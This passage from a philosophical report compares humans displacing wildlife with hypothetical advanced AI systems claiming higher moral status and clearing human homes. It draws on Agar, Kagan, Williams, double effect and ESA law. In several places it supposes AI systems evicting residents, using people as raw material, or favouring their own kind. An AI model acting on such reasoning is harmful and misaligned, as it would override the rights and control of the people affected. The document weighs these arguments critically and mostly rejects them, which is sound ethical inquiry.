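Agar argues that post-persons probably could exist, but that creating them would be wrong. Buchanan complains that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for higher status, and Agar thinks we should expect this. If the qualification is a way of reasoning, then anyone who really understood it could reason in that way, at least haltingly, and would therefore qualify. He compares this to the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which people really understand only if they can reproduce its key steps. He concludes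 that beings who lack a higher status can't properly describe what it requires. This explains why humans have no description, but they would also have none if no such status existed.

Agar argues by induction. Rocks have no moral weight, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more, so he counts three statuses in the range of minds that humans know. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, seems to have no upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, where someone could in principle know every word and rule. Agar thinks the limitless range above humans probably contains at least one further status. He compares his inference to the search for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from one known case, whereas he has three.

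Agar's three known statuses support his argument less than they seem to. Each step up adds a new ability, first to feel and then to reason about how to act. Being able to reason far more isn't obviously a new ability of that kind. Similarly, children gain legal powers at different ages, but nobody infers that someone who lived to 300 would gain several more. Agar can reply that humans would fail to imagine a truly new ability. That may be true, but then his argument rests more on the size of the unknown range than on the three known statuses.

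Agar also argues that humans should defer to sincere beings who think better than they do. He admits that the claim that 0.999 recurring equals 1 still seems absurd to him, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. Similarly, he thinks cleverer beings would know more of the facts that bear on moral status, make fewer mistakes, and probably recognise a status above ours.

The comparison leaves out two reasons why people trust mathematicians. A doubtful student can learn the proof that 0.999 recurring equals 1, and mathematicians gain nothing if she believes it. On Agar's account, the residents couldn't understand the systems' reasons for claiming higher status, so they couldn't check them, and the systems would gain the site. Agar requires sincerity, but sincere people also tend to overrate arguments that favour themselves. The residents would have better reason to defer if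 the systems reached conclusions that went against their own interests, or if other systems with no use for the site agreed with the claim.

### Sacrificing persons for benefits

Agar's warning about post-persons depends on a distinction between emergencies and opportunities. In what he calls a supreme emergency, killing a few people may be the only way to save very many. In a supreme opportunity, sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. People sometimes accept the first kind of sacrifice but almost never the second, which is why ethics committees forbid lethal experiments on humans, even those that could lead to valuable medicines. Clearing the houses is an opportunity, because its purpose is to give the systems room for more computing.

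Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice persons for benefits. One is that persons are capable of practical reason, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. The other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. He favours the second because people sacrifice lower beings to benefit higher ones. They feed carrots to rabbits, and they perform painful experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for humans.

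These are Williams's two options again, and the examples fit both. Carrots rank below rabbits but also can't feel anything, and monkeys rank below humans but also have little or no capacity for practical reason. Someone who thinks absolute level matters would therefore expect people to treat carrots and monkeys the way people already do. To support his explanation, Agar would need a case in which a being fully capable of practical reason may be sacrificed for a higher one, and no one has encountered such a case.

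If Agar is right, though, humans could lose a great deal to post-persons without the post-persons doing anything wrong. Douglas suggested that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replies that the known gaps in status are large and affect ordinary life. He also expects humans to get little compensation. Monkeys helped researchers develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, yet no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human patient for those treatments. He mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will turn all available matter and energy into material for thought. That could include human bodies and, presumably, the land under human towns.

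On this account, the residents could not justly complain about the clearing itself, only about the people who created the systems, since nobody had a duty to create such demanding beings. Agar therefore concludes that humans should avoid creating them even if the risk is only moderate.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) objects that Agar assumes post-persons would treat humans justly, but predicts the results from how humans now treat animals, whom they often mistreat. The right comparison would be with animals in a world where humans treated them justly, and those animals might be no worse off than if humans had never existed. If the council wronged the herons by giving them no other wetland, what happened to the herons is no evidence of what just post-persons would do to the residents.

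Douglas also thinks that creating post-persons could be right even if it left ordinary people worse off. He imagines a godlike observer of a world that contains animals but no persons. Creating persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should refrain. Agar therefore can't prove that creating post-persons would be wrong just by showing that it would cause uncompensated harm. But it doesn't follow that the new persons may take any particular marsh from the animals, because whether to create someone is a separate question from what they may do afterwards.

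Buchanan is less worried about post-persons than Agar is. He suggests that post-persons who were morally as well as intellectually enhanced might solve many human problems, avoid exploiting anyone, and respect people's attachment to running their own lives. Ordinary people might lose only privileges they no longer deserved. Whether a home is such a privilege depends on the same dispute about absolute and relative status.

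Jesse Gray, by contrast, ties moral status to vulnerability. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on human enhancement, summarizes this view, on which radical enhancement could lower a being's moral status. An AI system that keeps backups and can run in another building loses little if it can't have the site. On a view like Gray's, that would weaken its claim against people who have only one body and one home. But the view would also seem to give very fragile animals a strong claim, so it would not reassure the council.

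### Protection that rises by degrees

Shelly Kagan rejects the sharp lines that most of these arguments rely on. He holds a scalar view, on which moral status rises with the capacities that ground it. As Kahane and Caviola describe his view, the capacities that could ground a higher status all come in degrees, so people who believe in side constraints should extend weaker ones to animals. Kagan measures the strength of a right by how much good it takes to outweigh it.

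As a formula, the idea is that a newcomer may take a resource if *G* > *k* × *L*, where *G* is the gain, *L* is the present users' loss, and *k* is a number that rises with the present users' status. A utilitarian sets *k* at 1 for everyone. An absolute ban makes *k* infinite.

In the invented valley, the newcomers gained about 13 times as much as the present users lost when people replaced birds, and 250 times as much when AI minds replaced people. Someone who sets *k* at 5 for birds and 1,000 for people can therefore approve of the first clearing and reject the second. But if the valley could hold ten million AI minds instead of one million, the second figure would rise to 2,500, and a *k* of 1,000 would no longer protect the people.

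The survey answers suggest that some people set *k* for humans quite low. Among participants who thought saving enough lives could justify killing ten individuals, the average number required was 201 for humans and 51 for pigs, or about 20 to 1 and 5 to 1. A ratio of 20 to 1 wouldn't save the valley's residents. But these participants were thinking about saving lives, and people may demand much more, or refuse altogether, when the gain is only extra happiness for newcomers.

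The result of this test doesn't depend on the AI minds' own status, so they would do just as well in it if they ranked level with humans. Their status matters only if a unit of welfare counts for more when a being of higher status enjoys it, and someone who believes that status comes in degrees may reject that further claim.

A scalar view without an upper limit could also rank some humans above others. McMahan considers a "fully gradualist" version, on which side constraints get stronger with each increase in psychological capacity. Killing a brilliant person might then be worse than killing a dull one. He calls such views "profoundly counterintuitive" and warns that, even if they were true, people would misuse them to justify terrible acts. AI systems that claimed the houses on this basis would have to accept that a gifted human has a stronger right to a home than a less gifted one. Most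 people are more confident that this is false than that any theory of moral status is true.

### Humans with lower capacities

Drawing the line by mental capacity also makes it hard to place all humans above it and all other animals below it. Newborn babies can't reason about what to do, and neither can some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan separates two problems: finding a morally important difference between all humans and all other animals, and explaining how all humans can be equal when their capacities differ so much. He doubts that anyone can solve the first. A line low enough to include very young children probably includes chimpanzees as well, and one high enough to exclude every animal also excludes some humans.

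One common answer is that all humans share a rational nature, even if something prevents it from developing. McMahan replies that this isn't true of everyone. If a human fetus lacked some of the genes needed for a brain capable of reasoning, nothing in it would be directed towards reason. Doctors might be able to supply the missing genes, but scientists might also be able to give a kitten genes for rational thought, and few people think this possibility gives ordinary kittens a right to life.

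McMahan tries a compromise with two thresholds. Below the lower one, people may trade one individual's interests off against another's. Above the higher one, everyone has equal and very strong protection. In between, protection rises gradually, so a growing child doesn't gain equality all at once. Young children, some people with severe disabilities and some of the higher animals fall in this middle range. McMahan doesn't think the compromise answers every objection, and he concludes that egalitarian commitments seem to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations".

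Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give ordinary moral convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses the conviction that it would be terribly wrong to do painful and dangerous experiments on a person who can't consent and wouldn't benefit. Eva Kittay thinks no argument should persuade us to abandon this conviction. McMahan thinks even convictions this firm need scrutiny, and Peter Singer gives them no special authority. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) explains that philosophers first brought people with cognitive disabilities into the debate to help animals. They took for granted that such people are inviolable, and argued that common beliefs about animals with similar capacities were inconsistent with this.

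According to the same paper, the possibility of enhancement makes some of these inconsistencies worse. Someone who sets the line at practical reason, so that AI systems can't outrank her, has to explain why a baby is on her side of it. If she answers that babies count because they are human, she is no longer relying on capacities.

### What the rankings imply for displacement

If the threshold view has a single strong threshold, AI systems must not clear the houses for a better use, however advanced they become. If they are persons, they can offer to buy the houses, as any other person could. It may still be permissible for the council to drain the marsh, although Wendler's conclusion and the survey answers suggest that even herons have some protection beyond having their interests counted in the total.

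Views that allow post-persons are more dangerous for the residents, but less so than they first appear. A higher status for AI might affect who comes first when there isn't enough for everyone. If a flood hit the town and the last boat had room for either a resident or a post-person, the post-person might have the better claim to the seat. That claim wouldn't by itself entitle a post-person to throw out a resident who was already in the boat just to travel more comfortably. Patients with stronger claims may likewise go first on a transplant list, but they may not take another patient's kidneys. To justify the clearing, the systems would have to show that their rank weakens the protection residents already have. McMahan's degrees of inviolability don't imply this, but Agar's relative explanation does, and so does Nozick's hierarchy if the systems are at the top of it.

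Residents might also keep their homes but lose their say in how the world is run. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* observes that most adults are thought to have the right to set up political systems too complicated for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. Much more capable beings might likewise have the right to set up institutions that exclude ordinary adults. That would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't make eviction permissible, since a child who can't vote still has a right not to lose her bedroom to someone with a better use for it.

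The view based on an absolute level of practical reason protects most residents better than the other views do, but it protects some of them poorly. A baby in one of the houses is fairly safe, because evicting her would mean evicting her parents. A care home for adults whose disabilities have always prevented them from reasoning is a harder case. If nobody else depended on the building, AI systems that respected every person in the town could justify clearing it with the same reason the council gave for draining the marsh. Almost everyone would object, and most would say first that the people inside are human.

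## Loyalty to one's own kind

Neighbours who object to clearing the care home because the people inside are human may mean only that humans should look after humans. They needn't believe that humans rank above other beings or make better use of land. Bernard Williams defends this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. If he is right, a neighbour can consistently support draining the marsh and oppose clearing the houses, because she sides with her own species both times.

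### Importance without a cosmic measure

Williams starts with the old belief that humans have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who praised human dignity held it, and so did Luther, who thought God was centrally concerned with man's fallen state. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell also held it when he lamented how tiny humans are beside the universe, because having very little importance to the universe still means having some.

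Williams thinks the universe has no point of view, so humans can be neither important nor unimportant to it. They matter from the human point of view. On his view, someone who would rush into a burning building to save a stranger but not a heron is acting on the fact that humans are more important to her and to other humans, and is not claiming that they are more important in any absolute sense.

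Critics call this preference speciesism, by analogy with racism, and reply that it needs a reason and that "he's human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams answers by comparing how the two attitudes have worked in practice. Racists mostly discriminated without explaining themselves, and when they had to explain, they cited supposed weaknesses of intellect or character that were false and helped to keep the system going. People who favour humans do so openly, as when they speak of human rights, and they rarely cite language or technology to justify it. Citing these wouldn't help much anyway. Literature, for example, justifies spraying insects only if it is better that literature should flourish than that insects should, and this brings back the cosmic measure.

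Williams makes the same point against Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for attacking speciesism, who wants to replace species membership with properties such as self-awareness and rationality. He replies that if these properties count because humans value them, then being human counts too, because humans also value that.

Singer and other utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thinks that anyone who fully took in the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer objects that a sensible observer would take in the happiness as well. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, suggesting that no sane and decent person could bear that much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. This is a good reason to doubt that people could live by the observer's feelings,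 but a weaker objection to utilitarians who only want to compare totals, because they can calculate the totals without feeling what the observer feels.

Williams also points out that animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question humans face about them is how to treat them. A man who thought this was the only question about women would already be prejudiced. This difference seems a better reason for distinguishing species loyalty from racism, but while it holds for herons, it doesn't hold for AI systems that can argue back. Williams likewise says that anyone who thought the only question about intelligent aliens was how humans should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

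### Collaborators and resisters

Williams tests species loyalty by imagining several kinds of alien visitor. Some are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live very close to humans. Others look pleasant and have long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence or species pride causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove humans' prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

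Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, who accept the aliens' management, and resisters, who organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as members of an ethnic minority might appeal to loyalty when a larger group wants to absorb them. He thinks people already use this ethical idea whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They have never needed to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

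In the last version, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams doesn't claim that believers in universal moral principles would have to agree. But he doesn't see how those who were reluctant to agree could be sure that their reluctance was not one more self-serving prejudice. He writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?" Singer answered that he would be on "the side that does what is right", even in the fantastic case where this meant removing humanity.

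People who reject species loyalty can still object to displacement by AI by appealing to a side constraint that protects all persons, whether humans, aliens or AI systems. Williams would presumably ask why personhood should matter so much, but the constraint at least applies equally whoever stands to gain.

### Savulescu's attack and two defences

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau quotes at length, thinks that what matters morally is being a person, not being human. He calls the contrast with racism a historical accident, because a racist could treat whiteness as a reason in itself, without offering a false theory in support, and his conduct would be no better. This is a sound objection to relying on the contrast, and Williams grants that the contrast doesn't prove that the human prejudice is not a prejudice.

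Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, since it amounts to being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He argues that few would treat their silicon neighbours any differently, so biology can't be what people care about. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it, so the silicon neighbours would still count as human in that sense.

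*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and concludes that "there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist". Patrone places Williams among writers who think the ethics of technology must ask what it means to be human, as well as weigh rights, duties, benefits and harms. According to Grau, she suggests that Williams's idea of the human isn't simply biological.

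This defence makes species loyalty less arbitrary, but it also makes it less clear who belongs to the species. If silicon neighbours count as human because of how they have lived among people, an AI system that spent decades in the town might come to count as human too.

### Partiality based on a shared history

Savulescu later helped develop a milder form of species loyalty. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) begins with a man who can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or his brother on the other. Most people think he may save his brother, but not that he may save one stranger instead of two because the one shares his race. A defender of partiality must therefore explain why some attachments justify it and others don't.

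They suggest that a shared history could justify partiality towards humanity. Over a long biological and cultural past, humans developed the capacities that make them persons, and they shared that part of their past only with one another. A companion paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a shared past justifies partiality only if it produced something good. A former SS soldier, for example, shares a past with his comrades but has no good reason to favour them.

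Pugh and colleagues then imagine a burning building that holds a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien who is a person. They think a rescuer who can save only one must save the alien. If both are persons, the rescuer may plausibly choose the human. On their account, partiality can settle a choice between two persons with equal claims, but only after people have met their duties to all persons. Jeff McMahan doubts that species membership matters at all. If it does, he thinks it could justify doing at most "marginally more" for humans, without lowering what people owe to anyone else. Pugh and colleagues present their account as a sketch and concede that it might just be speciesism.

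### Refusing a better replacement

In the debate over AI succession, Nina Panickssery defends a more personal loyalty in *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025). She admits that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She would accept very gradual change in which each generation endorsed the next, as when humans evolved from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

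One reader answered that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. This shows that being inborn doesn't justify a preference. But people suppress the wish to hurt opponents because acting on it harms others, while someone who declines to be replaced may harm nobody. *The standard case for delaying AI* instead criticizes effective altruists, who aim to do as much good as possible, for usually basing their arguments for delay on an unstated speciesist assumption. That criticism doesn't apply to Panickssery, who states her assumption.

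G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. As Pugh and colleagues explain, he distinguished two reasons for it. People may keep an ancient pyramid because that particular pyramid is valuable, and a battered dining table because of what it means to their family. Cohen thought both reasons apply to humanity, the second because humans "are us". He allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh them.

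A commenter on *Alignment and succession* dismissed a comparison between replacing humanity and replacing a forest with plastic plants. The commenter said that plastic would obviously be worse, and that people should imagine a superforest that really was better. Cohen's bias would favour the old forest even then. It would also favour the old marsh over the houses, so a resident who uses it to argue for keeping the town has to explain why it wasn't also a reason to keep the marsh for the herons. Only the second reason, that humans are us, distinguishes the town from the marsh.

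### Favouring one's own and taking from others

Ordinary loyalty lets people favour their own when they share out what belongs to them or to nobody, but it doesn't let them take what others already have. A mother may pull her own child from a river before someone else's and spend her wages on him, but she may not evict the family next door to give him a playroom.

Loyalty might justify giving a new island with nothing living on it to homeless families instead of leaving it for herons. But herons already lived in the marsh, so although loyalty can explain why the council put families first, it doesn't establish that the marsh was available to give away. The council also needs the premise that the herons had no claim to the marsh, or only a very weak one.

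Williams doesn't say where loyalty stops. From his remarks on insecticides, he seems to think humans may kill insects without claiming to be more important in the universe, but insects in a crop threaten people's food, and the herons threatened nobody. He also says that humans will always act as other animals' "trustees", and trustees may not normally take what they look after for their own benefit. He grants that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

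Loyalty could instead mean giving human welfare more weight than other welfare. To keep the AI minds out of the invented valley, people would have to give human welfare more than 250 times as much weight, which is far more than "marginally more". The AI minds could also give their own welfare extra weight.

If loyalty permits taking from others, it justifies the council in draining the marsh, but it also seems to permit loyal AI systems to take people's houses. If it permits only favouring one's own, it justifies neither. A defender of the council could add that people owe herons very little and owe persons a great deal, but then that difference, not loyalty, distinguishes the two cases.

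### Whether AI systems may favour their own kind

Panickssery accepts that others may be loyal to their own kind too. In a reply to readers of her essay, she says it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects people to agree instead that they want the right to prefer their own families and that they want their species to exist. AI systems might want a similar right.

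On Williams's view, it would be hard to deny that AIs could have a reason to favour their own kind, since he thinks animals lack such a reason only because they can't reflect on it. An account based on shared history could be stricter. A million copies of an AI made last night would have identical memories but would have done nothing together, so they would have a weaker claim to favour one another than systems that had spent decades curing diseases together. If those systems had learned from human writing, they would also share part of humanity's cultural history, which might give them some reason to favour humans too.

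Allowing both humans and AI systems to favour their own kind is easier to accept if the permission covers only choosing whom to help. Suppose a storm cuts the power, and an abandoned generator could save either ten patients in a clinic or ten AI minds that would otherwise be lost for good. If humans who found it first would be allowed to save the patients out of loyalty, AI systems that found it first would be allowed to save the minds, but they still wouldn't be allowed to take a generator that belonged to the clinic.

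Power also limits what loyalty can justify. A mayor may favour her son when she buys birthday presents, but she may not give him a building permit he doesn't qualify for. AI systems that decided who got land and electricity would be in the position of a mayor issuing permits, so loyalty would be a poor excuse for favouring their own kind. Even where such favouritism is allowed, it isn't required, so engineers could also try to build systems without that loyalty.

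### Resisting and complaining

Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century philosopher of egoism, wrote that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Williams quotes this to explain why it would be crazy to debate the rights of aliens who proposed to eat humans.

Residents who rely only on loyalty are in Stirner's position. They may barricade the street or cut the power line, but they have given the AI systems no reason to stop, because loyalty to humans is a reason only for humans. Similarly, when two shipwrecked sailors swim for a plank that can hold only one, each may try to reach it first without wronging the other.

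Savulescu offers the residents even less support in the alien case. According to Grau, Savulescu thinks people might have good reason to resist out of self-interest even if morality required them to give way, much as a soldier might have good reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether the resistance could be morally justified.

The residents can complain that the systems act wrongly only if they have a reason that applies to the systems too, such as a rule that nobody may force persons out of their homes for someone else's benefit. AI systems capable of moral reasoning could understand such a rule, though a tiger can't. The complaint could also persuade outsiders, such as other AI systems with no use for the site. The residents' loyalty to one another would give those systems no reason to help, but they might help to stop a wrong. If the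 residents lost, the systems that cleared the site would owe them their houses back, or compensation, only if the clearing had wronged them.

Loyalty therefore gives a resident who accepts the consistency argument's conclusion a reason to fight for her street anyway, but it doesn't refute the argument. Stirner's standard would justify both a heron that stabs at an excavator driver and the driver who keeps digging.

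## Displacement as a side effect and harm as a means

The excavator driver draining the marsh does not aim to harm the herons. He wants the site dry, and his work would have gone just as well if every bird had flown off the night before. Most people think this matters morally. They find it cruel to torment a frog, but many see the deaths of frogs in a drainage scheme as a regrettable side effect of building housing. A defender of the council could use this difference against the consistency argument. She could say that humans harm wild animals only as a side effect, so someone who approves of this has not agreed that a stronger party may deliberately harm a weaker one. Her reply protects the residents only if displacement by AI would be deliberate in a way that the draining was not.

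### Double effect, condition by condition

The doctrine of double effect holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where they may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In the usual modern example, a terror bomber kills civilians so that their government will surrender, while a tactical bomber hits a military target, knowing that the blast will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine think only the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

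A traditional version, which the theologian Joseph Mangan set out in 1949, has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them.

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The person has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many philosophers add a duty to minimise the harm. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

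Suppose a farmer fells ten hectares of forest to grow maize. Felling trees is morally neutral in itself if the forest is his, but not if it belongs to a neighbour, and some philosophers think that wild animals have a claim to the places where they live. He intends to grow maize, not to kill the monkeys in the forest. Their deaths are not what makes the maize grow, so they are not his means, although he does need the monkeys not to come back and eat the crop. Whether his reason is serious enough to justify the harm depends on what the maize is for and how much the monkeys' losses count. To minimise the harm, he would have to wait until the nesting season was over, and he shouldn't fell the forest at all if he could grow the same maize on land that is already bare.

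Actual clearing often fails these last two tests. A speculator who clears a forest and leaves the land idle has no grave reason for doing so, even if he means the animals no harm. According to the encyclopedia's entry, not intending a harm isn't enough to excuse it. For example, a doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones can't defend herself by saying she meant only to relieve the pain.

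### The man who swings a bat

Nozick isolates the problem with an invented case. A man enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place where he can do it, and the swing will smash its skull. His pleasure comes from using his muscles and swinging well, not from hurting the cow. He could touch his toes instead, but would enjoy that less. Nozick asks whether the extra pleasure justifies the swing, and then supposes that the man faces the same choice every day with a different animal.

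Swinging a bat is harmless in itself, and the man neither intends the cow's death nor gets his pleasure from it. The only objection is that his pleasure is too small to justify the death, but most people think that is enough to make the swing wrong. Nozick then changes the case so that the man kills the animal for a bone, because a bat made of bone gives him slightly more pleasure than any other, and the death becomes a means to his pleasure. Someone who finds the two cases about equally bad must think that, at least for cows, the difference between means and side effects matters much less than how trivial the reason is.

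Building a golf course on the marsh would be very like the man swinging where he will hit the cow, since the golfers wish the herons no harm and could walk somewhere else. Houses would be easier to defend, even though the harm to the herons would be just as unintended. Hardly anyone would let the man swing if the cow were a person, so residents displaced by AI systems needn't accept "we didn't mean to hurt you" as a defense.

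### Using victims and removing obstacles

Intentions are surprisingly hard to identify. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a problem raised by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the government surrenders. His plan would work just as well if they were secretly safe in deep shelters, so on a narrow view of intention he doesn't intend to kill anyone. On that view, people hardly ever intend harm as a means, and the doctrine permits almost everything.

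The council could use the same trick and say that it intended only to have houses on the site, and that the herons' absence was a further consequence. This is believable about the deaths, because the birds might have survived somewhere else, but much less believable about the loss of the marsh. Herons can't live on a site covered with houses, and the council could hardly have planned the houses without also planning that loss. It seems most accurate to say that the council took the marsh from the herons on purpose and caused their deaths as a side effect.

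Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. If he does and they are harmed, Quinn calls this direct agency, even if the agent didn't intend the harm. The terror bomber's act qualifies because he intends his bombs to hit the civilians. Quinn thinks such choices are harder to justify because they carry an offensive presumption that the victims are available for the agent's purposes. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) bases a secular version of the doctrine on his distinction.

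Quinn also divides direct agency into opportunistic agency, in which the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and eliminative agency, in which the agent removes an obstacle that the victim presents. Quinn considers opportunistic agency more objectionable because it uses people. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the agent would have fared if the victims had never existed. An ivory hunter would have had nothing to sell, a rancher who shoots wolves would have been saved the trouble, and the council would have fared the same.

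| How the victims figure in the plan | Humans and wild animals | AI systems and humans |
|---|---|---|
| They are useful | Hunters kill elephants for ivory | Systems use people as raw material |
| They are in the way | Ranchers shoot wolves that return to a pasture | Systems drag out residents who refuse to leave |
| They make no difference | A council drains a marsh full of frogs | Systems dam a river and flood an inhabited valley |

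Taking land that animals occupy is not opportunistic agency, because the taker wants the land, which would be just as useful empty. Much of it is not eliminative either, since people can drain a frog's water without targeting the frog. It becomes eliminative when the animals resist or return. Farmers deliberately fence out deer, poison rats and shoot wolves.

This gives the council's defender the strongest version of her reply. Herons can't resist eviction as people can, so the council never had to act against them directly. The residents would lock their doors and hire lawyers, and the AI systems would have to remove them by force. Clearing the houses would then involve more direct agency than draining the marsh did.

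But the difference comes only from the residents' ability to resist. It would be strange if a harm were easier to justify because its victims could not resist. The systems could also avoid direct agency by diverting the river for cooling, using all the power, and waiting until the residents could no longer live there. Few residents would find this more acceptable than being forced out.

McMahan doubts that Quinn draws the distinction in the right place. Someone who summons a woman for jury duty deliberately involves her in a plan and restricts her liberty, but does nothing objectionable. Quinn answers that intention matters only when an act would violate a right anyway, in which case the intention makes the violation worse. McMahan replies with a case in which a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle, a one-in-a-million chance.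 The man did nothing wrong if he was thinking only about the car, but he behaved very badly if he sent his uncle out hoping that lightning would kill him and leave the man an inheritance, even though the request violated no right in either case.

If Quinn is right about rights, his distinction can't by itself show a moral difference between draining the marsh and clearing the town. If the herons have no right that the council could violate, its intentions towards them don't make draining the marsh any worse. And if the residents have a right to their houses, AI systems would violate it by clearing them even if the systems never thought about the residents. On McMahan's view, intention matters in itself, so a council that drained the marsh because it hated the herons' noise would act worse than one that wanted housing. But AI systems that wanted only the site would be like the council that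 wanted housing.

### Mice in the wheat field

The most practical test of using double effect to excuse killing animals has been a dispute about harvests. In 2003 the animal scientist Steven Davis argued that people who want to kill as few animals as possible should eat some grass-fed beef instead of giving up meat. He estimated that growing crops kills 15 wild animals per hectare each year, and that pasture kills half as many. Across 120 million hectares of American cropland, that is 1.8 billion deaths a year. If half the land became pasture, the total would fall to 1.35 billion.

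In a reply the same year, Gaverick Matheny argued that Davis had compared equal areas of land instead of equal amounts of food. A hectare of crops feeds many more people than a hectare of pasture. Matheny estimated that about 0.3 wild animals die each year to feed a vegan and 1.5 to feed someone on the diet Davis proposed, which reverses Davis's result.

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Lamey re-examined the field studies behind Davis's figure. In one of them, researchers put radio collars on 33 wood mice in English cereal fields. The combine harvester killed one, but predators killed about half of the mice after the harvest removed their cover. In *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018), Bob Fischer and Lamey extrapolated from the available studies to more than seven billion deaths a year in the United States, but they considered this figure much too high. Part of the uncertainty is philosophical,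 because the count depends on whether farmers are responsible for deaths caused by predators such as owls. A mouse that dies because it lost its cover is a victim of displacement in the sense used here.

Lamey also appealed to double effect. A wheat farmer would be glad if every mouse escaped, whereas nobody can produce beef without killing a steer. Davis had anticipated this argument and replied that the animal is dead either way. He is right about what the mouse loses, but the farmer and the slaughterman may still have treated their victims differently.

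The defence covers only side effects, so it applies to deaths caused by the harvester but not to those caused by rat poison, which farmers put out in order to kill. It also requires farmers to look for less harmful methods each year, as Nozick's man would have to look each day for somewhere else to swing. And a vegan who relies on it must allow the same defence to the vegan aliens in Southan's story, who starve humans only as a side effect of feeding themselves. She can still object that starving humans is out of proportion to what the aliens gain, but then she is no longer relying on the difference between intended and unintended harm.

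### Harm that nobody intends

Matthew Calarco, a philosopher who writes about animals, thinks his field focuses too much on what people intend. He calls this habit "intentionalism", according to *In Pursuit of Animal Justice*, Castelló's (2025) review of his book *The Three Ethologies*. He objects that environmental harm often comes from indirect and unintentional acts, and that it can be hard to say where the victim begins and ends. He wants writers on animals to look instead at systems and structures, including the history of colonisation.

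His criticism fits displacement well. Suppose a county has forty marshes and forty councils, and each council drains one. None intends to rid the county of herons. Each can truthfully say that its marsh held only a fortieth of the birds and that its families needed homes. If we judge the councils one at a time by double effect, all forty might pass, even though together they would have removed every heron from the county.

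A defender of the doctrine can answer that proportion should take account of what the other councils are doing. That would help, but it shifts attention from intentions to the combined result, which is roughly what Calarco asks for. The residents might face the same difficulty with AI if a hundred separate systems each took a little of the town's water and power without any of them intending to make the town uninhabitable.

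### "Harm" in the Endangered Species Act

American regulators have had to decide whether destroying an animal's home counts as harming the animal. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, and defines "take" with ten verbs, among them hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap and harm. According to the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the Fish and Wildlife Service ruled in 1975 that "harm" included significant damage to the environment. In 1981 it narrowed this to damage that actually kills or injures wildlife, for example by seriously impairing its breeding, feeding or sheltering. This report uses "displacement" in nearly the same sense, but without requiring actual death or injury.

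The law did not forbid all such harm. In 1982 Congress allowed permits for takings that a summary of *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter Of Communities For A Great Oregon* describes as "incidental to and not the purpose of" a lawful activity. According to a legal complaint from the Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group, applicants must minimise and mitigate the damage and must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild. These terms resemble double effect, except that the law measures proportion by what happens to the species, so a permit could let a developer kill many individual animals as long as enough others remained.

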